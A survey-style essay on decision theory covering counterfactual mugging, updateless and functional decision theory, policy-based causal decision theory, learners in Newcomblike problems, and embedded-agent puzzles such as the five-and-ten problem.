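The extra $\pi$ means that what she would do after one observation can change what she gets after another, so she can't maximise the terms one at a time. (If her policy also affects which state comes about, $Cr(s)$ has to depend on it too.)

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the rules and asks for the money.

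| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is better by $4,950. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings her nothing.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The person asked to pay didn't know about the game in advance, so she couldn't sign a contract that would penalise her for refusing. She will never meet Omega again. She also can't justify paying by appealing to other branches of a quantum universe, because the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

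Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If they are right with probability $r$ whichever policy she has, paying is worth $5{,}000r - 50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-r)$, so paying is better if $r$ is above 0.505. The figure for Newcomb's problem was similarly low. But here, as Barnett notes in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, both EDT and CDT recommend refusing. Under both theories, the agent conditions on tails, after which paying is no longer evidence that she will receive any money.

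A commenter on Nesov's post gives a more everyday version. Two tickets remain in a draw for $10,000, and a neighbour buys one for you at $100 while you are out. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Some readers feel you owe him the money. Others point out that you have to keep living next to him, and that nothing in the story makes the prize depend on your willingness to repay a loss. Those ordinary reasons to pay are absent in Omega's case.

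### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed an algorithm that pays. It became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT) because the agent values its options by its original credences, even after an observation.

Dai writes for an AI that can read its own source code. The agent is a program $S$, which receives an input $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output $Y$. The world is also a program, which runs $S$ at one or more points. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, it has a list of candidates, and it chooses as follows:

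1. It takes its actual input $X$ and considers each possible output $Y$.
2. For each $Y$, it estimates how the candidate programs would run if $S$ returned $Y$ on that input. This includes any point where a predictor works out what $S$ would do.
3. It averages the utilities of those runs, without first discarding the worlds that $X$ rules out, and returns the output with the highest average.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

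$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\cdot U(E),$$

where $E$ is a complete history of how all the programs run, and $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability of that history if the algorithm returns $Y$ on $X$. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves open how it would work.

Suppose the agent in the mugging starts with $100. If it returns "pay" on the input "tails", it ends with nothing in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", it ends with $100 in both worlds. The agent therefore pays even though its input is "tails", because Omega's prediction in the heads world depends on what $S$ returns on that input.

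An agent of this kind can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, and its input is the list of colours so far. Suppose the first ball is red. The world program asks for an output on the input "red" only if the order of the balls begins with red, so the other orders have no bearing on the answer. In four ninths of the orders that do, the second ball is red too. The agent therefore averages

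$$\tfrac49\log q + \tfrac59\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 4/9$, the same answer that conditioning gives. An updateless agent departs from this only if its output here also affects what happens in worlds where it sees something else.

### Two copies with different numbers

In February 2010 Dai published a case that this first version, now called UDT 1.0, doesn't handle. Two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2. Each has to pick A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match.

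The copy that sees 1 values returning A at $10 times the probability that the other copy would then return B on input 2. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to pick either letter, A and B are both worth $5. It needs a rule for breaking ties, but the other copy has the same rule, so if the rule is alphabetical, they both pick A and get nothing. If it reasons instead that two copies of one program will probably give the same output, both letters are worth less and it still has no reason to prefer either. It would succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to link A on 1 with B on 2, but nothing in the algorithm supplies that link.

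UDT 1.1 chooses a whole mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation,

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\cdot U(E),$$

and after finding the best mapping $f^*$, the algorithm looks up $f^*(X)$.

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two of the mappings tie for best, but now the tie does no harm. Both copies make this calculation before using their numbers, so the same alphabetical rule leads both to the mapping in the second row. One then returns A and the other B.

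Changing one choice at a time can miss a better policy. UDT 1.0 uses its original credences instead of conditioning on its input, but it still considers one input at a time, so giving up conditioning isn't enough to make an agent select a policy. UDT 1.1 does select a whole policy, but the two versions agree in counterfactual mugging because the agent has only one choice to make.

### Strategies, functions and causes

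Philosophers have proposed theories along the same lines. Meacham (2010) thinks it regrettable if a decision theory has an agent act differently from how she would have bound herself to act, given the chance. As Barnett presents it, Meacham's theory ranks *comprehensive strategies*, which assign an act to every possible combination of credences, utilities and available acts. The *cohesive expected utility* of a strategy $\pi$ is

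$$EU(\pi) = \sum_i Cr(ICr_i)\sum_o ICr_i(o : \pi)\cdot U(o).$$

Each $ICr_i$ is a possible set of *initial credences*, the ones the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. The sum over $i$ allows for her uncertainty about what those are. The colon is meant to be neutral between an evidential reading and a causal one. Like UDT 1.1, this theory selects a whole mapping. It recommends paying Omega if the agent's initial credences treat the coin as fair and Omega as reliable.

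*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that anything else computing the same function will produce the same output. Suppose she and an exact psychological twin can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under FDT, she compares a world where both cooperate with one where both defect, so she cooperates.

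FDT's published formula selects acts. In Barnett's simplified version,

$$EU_F(a) = \sum_o Cr(o \mid do(\text{FDT} = a))\cdot U(o),$$

where $do(\text{FDT}=a)$ means that we set the function's output to $a$ and trace what follows, leaving alone whatever doesn't depend on it. The original formula also takes the agent's observations as an input. It therefore finds the best act for one set of observations, as UDT 1.0 does. Barnett describes a graphical form of UDT as the version of FDT that selects policies.

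It is hard to say what would follow if the function output $b$. The function has only one output for a given input. If that output is $a$, then $b$ is logically impossible, and in classical logic anything follows from an impossibility, including that $b$ makes her a billionaire. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem, because people reason sensibly about mathematical claims they haven't settled. Barnett is willing to grant that, since there is no agreed analysis of causation either, but prefers a theory that never needs such suppositions. Dai's mathematical intuition faces the same difficulty. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) also calls FDT's counterfactuals opaque, and redefines the theory as a search over programs, given a computable representation of the environment. If those programs are rules for responding to inputs, this version of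 FDT selects policies.

Barnett's own proposal is *policy-based causal decision theory*, in which every link between the agent and the predictor is physical:

$$EU_P(a) = \sum_o Cr(o \mid do(\text{POLICY} = \pi_{D,a}))\cdot U(o).$$

Here $\pi_{D,a}$ is the property of being the kind of agent who does $a$ in decision problem $D$. CDT and Barnett's theory can use the same causal diagram for Newcomb's problem. CDT sets the act and leaves the prediction unchanged, while Barnett's theory sets the policy, which causes both the act and the prediction, and so recommends taking one box. The agent still chooses an act, but she evaluates it by what would follow from being disposed to do it.

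This makes it important to say what physical thing the policy is. Barnett identifies it with the earliest thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as an AI's original source code. Suppose two students each build an agent, and the agents play the twin game against each other. If both students copied one algorithm from a whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, and each agent should cooperate. If the students instead just had the same favourite decision theory, neither design causes the other, and each agent should defect. FDT may treat the two cases alike, since in both cases the two agents compute the same function.

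A blackmail case raises the same question. A researcher has a copy of an AI's source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the AI pays him $100 to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it always refuses. CDT treats the probability $p$ of an attack as fixed, so the expected value is $-150p$ with the rewrite and $-100p$ without it, and CDT recommends against the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that a causal theory that selects policies would also recommend against it, because the researcher already has his copy. Barnett replies that the original code caused both the copy and the AI's later conduct. If the policy is that code, then being disposed to refuse prevents the attack.

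### Three problems for policy selection

One objection to all such theories is that agents choose acts and are stuck with their policies. Barnett answers that a policy is a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act. Someone who can freely choose her act in one problem therefore also chooses among the policies that contain it. This inference seems hasty to me. The woman with Newcomb's boxes may be free to take one box instead of both, yet have no control over what she was like when the predictor examined her. Barnett concedes that defenders of CDT could accept the point about pairs and still deny that the further consequences of a policy matter.

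Critics also say that policy selection replaces the question of which act is rational with that of which disposition is worth having. Barnett replies that the theory still answers the first question, and differs only in how it values the act.

The remaining problem is that a policy theory may commit an agent to rules about rationality that look false. One such rule is that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is rational to act as though you had. In an example Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but anyone who registered an interest last year gets $100 off. She has credence $p$ that she registered. Signing up is therefore worth

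$$50p - 50(1-p) = 100p - 50,$$

and she should sign only if $p$ is at least 0.5. The best plan was to register and then sign, so a theory that told her to carry out her part of the best plan would have her sign even if she had almost certainly forgotten to register.

Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they disagree about the act the agent is now choosing. The policy of signing then doesn't specify what she did last year, and $p$ stays the same. Barnett denies that this repair is ad hoc, because if the agent is really unsure whether she registered, the policy under her control can't settle whether she did. The drawback is that the theory, unlike UDT 1.1, doesn't compare whole plans.

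A related worry is that irrational behaviour is sometimes beneficial. In an example from Derek Parfit, an armed robber threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit says that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does afterwards is irrational. Barnett thinks both belong to the best policy and are therefore rational. The man still needs the drug because the robber can't observe his policy directly and has to see some sign of it.

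### What a learner settles on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study which policies an agent will arrive at by trial and error in *Newcomblike decision processes*, where rewards and later states depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. Their main example is a self-driving car. If the car randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and the careful days may well turn out better than the aggressive ones. But if other drivers learn that all cars of this type are careful, they start cutting in front of these cars.

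In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability $x$, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other holds 5. One-boxing is then worth $10x$ on average and two-boxing $10x + 5$, so the whole policy is worth

$$x\cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x+5) = 5 + 5x.$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10 each time. Yet at every value of $x$, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one.

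Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the reward from each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent keeps finding that two-boxing pays more. As it two-boxes more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and if the agent's policy converges, it converges to two-boxing, which then pays 5. More generally, any policy these agents converge to must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy uses is a best act given that policy. This theorem assumes that the estimates become accurate and that the agent eventually takes the act with the highest estimate almost always. An agent that stops exploring can still settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay.

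These agents follow policies but assign values to acts, so they miss the best policy. Learners that assign values directly to policies generally converge on the best one they consider, according to earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. Suppose Death predicts the woman's probability of going to Aleppo and goes there with the same probability. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the journey doesn't affect the payoff, going to each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An agent that always favours whichever act currently looks best, apart from occasional experiments, can't converge on this policy, because it never gives two acts equal probability. A *softmax* agent, which gives better-looking acts higher probability and gradually becomes less random, can. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax agent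 in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so that the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agent reliably found this policy if its randomness decreased slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but agents can fail to reach it. They construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy gives each act equal probability, and a softmax agent that comes close to this policy tends to move away. They also ran agents on rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the agent does. The agents kept switching between moves, and for one type of agent the cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these agents never settle, but have no proof.

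They work mainly with simple agents that store a separate estimate for each act, and they don't analyse methods that adjust the policy directly. They also expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does rather than what it would do.

### When the agent may be the prediction

CDT might recommend one-boxing after all if the predictor works by simulating the agent. A simulated agent facing simulated boxes can't tell that she isn't the real one. Cooper and colleagues begin with an agent who thinks it equally likely that she is real and that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, taking one box loses her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

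$$0.5\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5\cdot 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

dollars. She needs a credence of only about one in a thousand that she is the simulation, though she must also care, if she is, about how much the real agent gets.

The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates telling her that it landed tails. When she hears "tails", she may be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. If she gives each possibility a credence of one half, paying is worth $0.5\cdot 10{,}000 - 0.5\cdot 100 = 4{,}950$ dollars, the same as before the toss. Being told "tails" no longer shows that the coin landed tails, so she hasn't ignored any evidence.

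For a less reliable predictor, her credence about where she is has to be right as well. Cooper and colleagues describe one with an accuracy of 75%. Before the prediction, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin, filling the box at random after heads and simulating the agent after tails. There is then one agent in the heads world and two in the tails world, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Generalised thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, so one-boxing is better by

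$$\tfrac13\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac23\cdot 1{,}000 \approx 332{,}667.$$

This comes to exactly $499,000 when multiplied by 1.5, the average number of agents who face the choice. Halving gives a credence of 1/4, which also favours taking one box here but doesn't reproduce the earlier figure.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends. In their model, other parts of the world act according to *dependence functions* of the agent's policy. If she cooperates with probability $p$, for instance, her twin might cooperate with probability

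$$F(p) = \tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43p^3.$$

We would get this if the twin simulated her three times, took the majority choice, and then followed it with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. In their example the twin chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one real agent. Her credence that she is real should therefore be 1/7.

Only certain polynomial dependence functions have an exact model of this kind. Simulation models can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as we like, and as the approximation improves, their best policies approach the best policy in the original problem. If the function is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign credences without describing any simulations, and CDT then endorses every ex ante optimal policy. CDT may also endorse other policies, so an agent who uses it could still settle on a worse one.

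The method fails for some discontinuous dependence functions. Suppose a predictor fills the box if the agent is certain to take one box, but leaves it empty if the probability is 99.9999%. No fixed number of simulated choices would reliably tell these policies apart. Cooper and colleagues find that in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of where one is makes CDT compatible with the best policy in every case. They also have to assume that simulated or predicted acts at different times are independent draws from fixed policies, and show that the method can fail without this assumption. The continuity requirement may not be a serious limitation in practice because, as Bell and colleagues point out, an environment that estimates an agent's probabilities by sampling its choices will respond to them continuously.

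The method also requires her to identify with a prediction that may not be a simulation. If Omega only looks up her answers to a questionnaire, there is no simulated person who might be wondering what to do. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps treat anything that will reliably match her choice as if it were a copy of her. That is a substantial claim about what an agent is, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

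### Which standpoint counts

The value of $4,950 depends on a credence of one half in heads. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where this credence comes from. In Nesov's story, the agent was never both aware of the game and unsure how the coin had landed.

The theories differ in whose credences they use. Dai uses those the programmer built into the agent, and Meacham uses those of someone with no evidence. Barnett uses the agent's present credences, but sets aside what the agent has observed since her policy came into being. Barnett objects that Meacham gives little reason to return to complete ignorance, and that what matters in Newcomb's problem is taking up an earlier position in time. How early that position is also matters. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor had read the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner planning at any later time would still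 take both boxes.

The answer also depends on which other predictors the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that, before meeting either, the agent has a credence of $p$ that it will meet No-mega and $1-p$ that it will meet Omega. Being a payer is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and being a refuser $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An updateless agent must still consider No-mega after meeting Omega, while an agent that conditions on the meeting can ignore it. Defenders reply that there is no special reason to consider No-mega, since we could equally imagine a third predictor who rewards payers. They may be right that the two cancel out, but that depends on the agent's original credences, which the theory doesn't supply.

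Abram Demski's essay *coherent care* acknowledges that the need for a prior is a real drawback of UDT. An agent can apply CDT or EDT using only the beliefs she has when she acts, whereas an updateless agent also needs her original beliefs, and it isn't clear which mathematical truths these should include. If Omega used a distant digit of $\pi$ instead of the coin, she would have to start out uncertain about that digit, even though arithmetic determines it.

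Demski nevertheless rejects the compromise on which theories of acts and theories of policies answer different questions. He sees a decision problem as a set-up into which we can put different decision procedures, rather than as a single moment with some beliefs and a list of acts. The set-up may run a procedure at several points, including in situations that a predictor merely imagines. He thinks we should judge a procedure by how well it does on average. He also requires the agent's beliefs to be *calibrated*, meaning that they match what happens when that procedure faces the problem.

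Demski considers two ways to define this. One lets a predictor consult the agent about an observation that never takes place, and on that definition UDT is optimal. The other requires the agent to know that she may exist only in the predictor's imagination. This is closer to the approach of Cooper and colleagues, and it favours theories that update. Demski prefers the first because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could come to see the two as equally general. His argument for policies is therefore strongest for someone who already accepts average performance as the right test, and a defender of CDT would dispute that test.

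### Setting aside what one has seen

It seems irrational for an agent to give weight to a world she knows isn't actual. Barnett replies that the agent still uses her observation to look up what her policy prescribes, but admits to having "no compelling argument" for paying in the mugging itself. Barnett relies instead on other examples, in which people benefit from being able to give reliable assurances.

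The objection is stronger when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because if it recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left out the million. Schwarz objects that she knows the million is there, and FDT treats that knowledge as irrelevant. Defenders of FDT answer that people who would take both boxes seldom see a million.

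In a symmetrical version of the mugging, refusing can cost an agent money in the actual world too. Omega asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. An agent who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one who always refuses gets nothing. A causal reasoner who has seen heads refuses, because paying now has no effect on what she would have done after tails. An evidential reasoner may still pay, because paying after heads is a good sign that she would have paid after tails. So the example counts against combining CDT with conditioning, but it doesn't show that conditioning is always a mistake.

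Another worry is that a swindler could exploit an agent who pays, by tossing a coin until it lands tails and only then explaining the game. Barnett answers that this would be a different decision problem, in which the policy of paying has no benefits and the theory recommends refusing. That is correct, but the agent can act on it only if she knows which problem she is in. She must set aside what she has learned about how the coin landed, while relying on what she has learned about how Omega decided to toss it.

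Demski allows for agents who refuse to pay. If an agent wants money in the real world but not in one that might have been, how the coin landed is part of what she cares about. Her decisions should still serve a common purpose, but that purpose needn't include enriching a counterpart in the world where the coin landed heads. On this view, whether to pay depends partly on her values, and she needn't care about all the possible outcomes in proportion to their original probabilities.

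### The number of policies

UDT 1.1 has to compare every mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose an agent acts ten times, choosing between two acts each time, and makes a yes-or-no observation before every act except the first. She could face a choice after any of $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ possible histories of observations, so she has $2^{1023}$ policies, or about $10^{308}$. If the outcome depended only on the acts she performed, backward induction would need just 1,023 comparisons. But if the outcome can depend on the whole policy in any way, a single policy might lead to a good outcome and every other to a bad one, and no method could be sure of finding that policy without trying nearly all of them.

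Dai presents his exhaustive search only to make the idea clear, and expects a practical agent to use something cleverer. UDT 1.0 and Barnett's theory require far fewer comparisons, because they consider only the acts available on the present input. But an agent who considers one input at a time can fail to coordinate with her copies. The alternative is to assume that the environment responds to policies in some limited way. For example, if predictors consider only three of the 1,023 histories, the agent can compare the eight combinations of acts for those three and use backward induction for the rest. She then needs to know which three they are before she observes anything.

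## Agents that predict their own actions

Omega needs a model of the agent to predict what she will do. An agent who is part of the world she has beliefs about could have such a model too, and would then predict her own future acts as well as other events, such as the weather. Philosophers who reject act credences would object to her predicting the choice she is making now. Several researchers in artificial intelligence have built models of this kind anyway, and we can use them to see how an agent's predictions about herself affect her choices.

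### A model with the agent inside it

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent that takes turns acting and observing, for a fixed number of steps. The world also has a *hidden state* $s$, which the agent never sees directly, and which may affect both what it observes and what it does. If $a_i$ and $e_i$ are the act and the observation at step $i$, and $h_i$ is the history before that step, the agent's credence in a hidden state and a whole history $h$ is

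$$\mu(s,h) = \mu(s)\prod_i \mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)\cdot\mu(e_i \mid s, h_i, a_i).$$

The factors $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)$ are act credences.

Their simplest example involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all people have it, and having it is worth −10. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. In her model, infected people pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20%. If she pets it, her credence that she is infected becomes 0.8, and if she doesn't, it becomes 0.2. EDT therefore gives

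$$EU_E(\text{pet}) = 0.8\cdot(-9) + 0.2\cdot 1 = -7, \qquad EU_E(\text{leave}) = 0.2\cdot(-10) = -2,$$

and tells her to leave the kitten alone. CDT keeps her credence at 0.5 for both acts, which makes petting worth −4 and leaving −5.

Everitt and colleagues require every act to have positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that is possible in that state. Otherwise EDT may have nothing to calculate. The probability of an observation given an act is

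$$\mu(e \mid a) = \frac{\mu(a, e)}{\mu(a)},$$

and if the agent is certain that she won't do $a$, this is zero divided by zero. Since it also keeps her from being certain of any act, the requirement matches the weak thesis about act credences.

But the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so she is sure to perform one particular act in any given situation. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch between the model and the agent. They point out that the world contains the agent and might alter her program so that she doesn't do what she planned, and they assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to her. This is a large assumption in the kitten example. Someone who follows EDT leaves the kitten alone whether or not she is infected, so the figures of 80% and 20% don't describe her. If she knew that, she would learn nothing about her health from leaving the kitten alone.

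### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about its own choice can cause an agent worse problems than an undefined fraction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain this with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that can reason about its own source code. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

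Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Suppose there is a proof of $P$ and the agent searches long enough to find it. It then takes the $5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because in classical logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this by the same steps. Löb's theorem states that

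$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P,$$

where $\Box$ means "it is provable that". In other words, if we can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, we can prove $P$. So there is a proof of $P$, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The rule slightly favours the $5, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof of what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better act. That agent takes the $10, because it can very easily prove that each bill is worth its face value. If its surroundings are harder to predict, the shortest proof may again be misleading.

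If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the probabilities are well defined, but they may still not be sensible. Soares and Fallenstein (*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, 2015) imagine an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. We can add this to the choice between the two bills, using invented numbers. The agent has a credence of 0.001 that its circuits are damaged, which would cost it $1,000. It thinks that a damaged agent would almost certainly take the $10 and that an undamaged one would do so once in 100,000 times. Both acts have positive probability, as Everitt and colleagues require. But given that it takes the $10, the agent is 99% likely to be damaged, so EDT values the $10 at about −$980 and the $5 at about $5. The agent takes the $5, as it expected to, so nothing corrects it. CDT leaves the probability of damage at 0.001 for both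 acts and values the $10 at $9 and the $5 at $4.

Another remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, so that it learns the results from experience. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent mustn't be able to predict when it is about to experiment, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and not generalise from them. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. Even then, an act done as an experiment may have different results from the same act done habitually. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent won't get the job if stealing is its normal policy, but if it steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing.

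### What counts as evidence when planning ahead

An agent with several steps ahead of it has to decide which of its acts to treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues value a policy $\pi$ step by step. If $u(e)$ is the utility of an observation, the value of doing $a$ after the history $h$ is

$$V(h, a) = \sum_e q(e)\,\big[u(e) + V(h, a, e)\big],$$

where $V(h,a,e)$ is the value of continuing with $\pi$ from there. Their three theories differ only in the probability $q(e)$:

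| Theory | Probability of the next observation | What she treats as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e \mid h, a)$ | the past and the next act |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e \mid h, a, \pi)$ | the past, the next act and all later acts under $\pi$ |
| Causal | $\mu(e \mid h, do(a))$ | the past only |

All three also require the agent to choose a policy that she will still want to follow at every later step. This prevents one kind of abuse of the policy-evidential theory, in which an agent might hope to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. The requirement usually rules out this plan, because the improbable act wouldn't be the best one if it did rain.

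There could have been a fourth theory, in which the agent intervenes on all her later acts as well as the next one. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives the same probabilities as the causal theory. To intervene on an act, we delete the factor $\mu(a_i \mid s, h_i)$ from the model and put in the act that $\pi$ prescribes. If the present step is $t$ and the last is $m$, the probability of the next observation is then

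$$\sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\sum_{e_{t+1},\dots,e_m}\ \prod_{i=t}^{m}\mu(e_i \mid s, h_i, \pi(h_i)).$$

The observation at step $m$ appears only in the last factor, and the probabilities of all the things she might observe there add up to 1, so that factor drops out. The factor for step $m-1$ drops out next, and so on back to $t+1$. That leaves

$$\sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\cdot\mu(e_t \mid s, h, \pi(h)) = \mu(e_t \mid h, do(\pi(h))).$$

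The later acts have disappeared because they could affect the agent's view of the next observation only as evidence, and an intervention isn't evidence. The proof doesn't apply to Barnett's policy-based theory, because Barnett intervenes on the agent's original code, which exists before the prediction, rather than on a series of acts that come after it.

The causal theory depends on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. If we rewrite the model with only one possible hidden state and treat all remaining uncertainty as chance in the environment, the observable probabilities stay the same, and so do both evidential theories. The causal theory then agrees with the action-evidential one, because an act can't be evidence about which hidden state holds when only one is possible. According to Everitt and colleagues, nobody has a general principle for deciding whether uncertainty belongs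 in the hidden state or in the environment.

### Whether to see the doctor

Everitt and colleagues add a doctor to the kitten example to distinguish the two evidential theories. The agent can first have the doctor test for the parasite and remove it, which lowers her utility by 4. If she skips the doctor, she meets a kitten with probability 0.2 when infected and 1 when healthy. She then pets it or leaves it, with the same probabilities and utilities as before. In her model, infected and healthy people are equally likely to see the doctor, so skipping the visit isn't evidence about her health.

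If she meets a kitten, she should leave it alone under both evidential theories. Her credence that she is infected is then 1/21, so leaving the kitten alone is worth −10/21. The remaining choice is between seeing the doctor, worth −4, and the policy of skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone.

On the action-evidential theory, she has a credence of $0.5\cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ that she is infected and will meet no kitten, and 0.6 that she will meet one. Skipping the doctor is worth

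$$0.4\cdot(-10) + 0.6\cdot\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right) \approx -4.29,$$

so she should see the doctor. The causal theory agrees, although it would have her pet a kitten if she met one. Skipping the doctor and petting is worth −4.4 on that theory.

The policy-evidential theory also takes into account, at the start, that she would leave a kitten alone. Healthy people are more likely to do that, so she becomes more confident that she is healthy. The paper's appendix gives the probabilities. Among people who skip the doctor, 40% are healthy and leave a kitten alone, 2% are infected and leave a kitten alone, and another 40% are infected and meet no kitten. People in this last group also perform a second act, which has no effect, and half of them perform the act her policy prescribes. So only 20% of the total count as following her policy without meeting a kitten. Her credence that she is infected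 is therefore $0.22/0.62 \approx 0.35$, and skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, so she stays at home.

This result depends on how often people who meet no kitten perform the prescribed act, which has no effect. If they performed it more than about 62% of the time, the policy-evidential theory would also recommend going to the doctor. If they had no second act at all, they would all count as following the policy, and her credence that she was infected would be $0.42/0.82 \approx 0.51$, slightly *higher* than before. This happens because the theory conditions on the acts she actually performs, and someone who meets no kitten can't violate a policy about what to do with one. To learn from what she *would* do, she would need credences about what infected and healthy people would do in situations that never arise. If she instead conditioned on being someone who would leave a kitten alone,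 her credence that she was infected would be 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2.

Everitt and colleagues describe the choice between their evidential theories as whether to update on "what I do next" or on "the kind of agent I am". But the policy-evidential theory they define is closer to updating on "everything I am going to do".

### Contracts and peeking

Everitt and colleagues also applied the three theories to two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. In one, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The predictor then predicts her choice, taking the contract into account. In the other, she can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

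| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| With a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| With a look | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | leave it | leave it | pet it |
| Kitten and doctor | doctor, leave it | no doctor, leave it | doctor, pet it |

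The evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, which is worth $990,000, so they have no use for the contract. If the causal agent is 50% confident that the million would be there without the contract, she expects $501,000 from refusing to sign and taking both boxes, and $700,000 from signing and taking one. If she were more than about 70% confident, she wouldn't sign.

When she can look, looking and then taking one box whatever she sees has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as not looking. But she can't adopt this policy, because once she saw the million she would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. An updateless agent could adopt it. The policy-evidential agent treats her policy as evidence but still chooses her acts one at a time.

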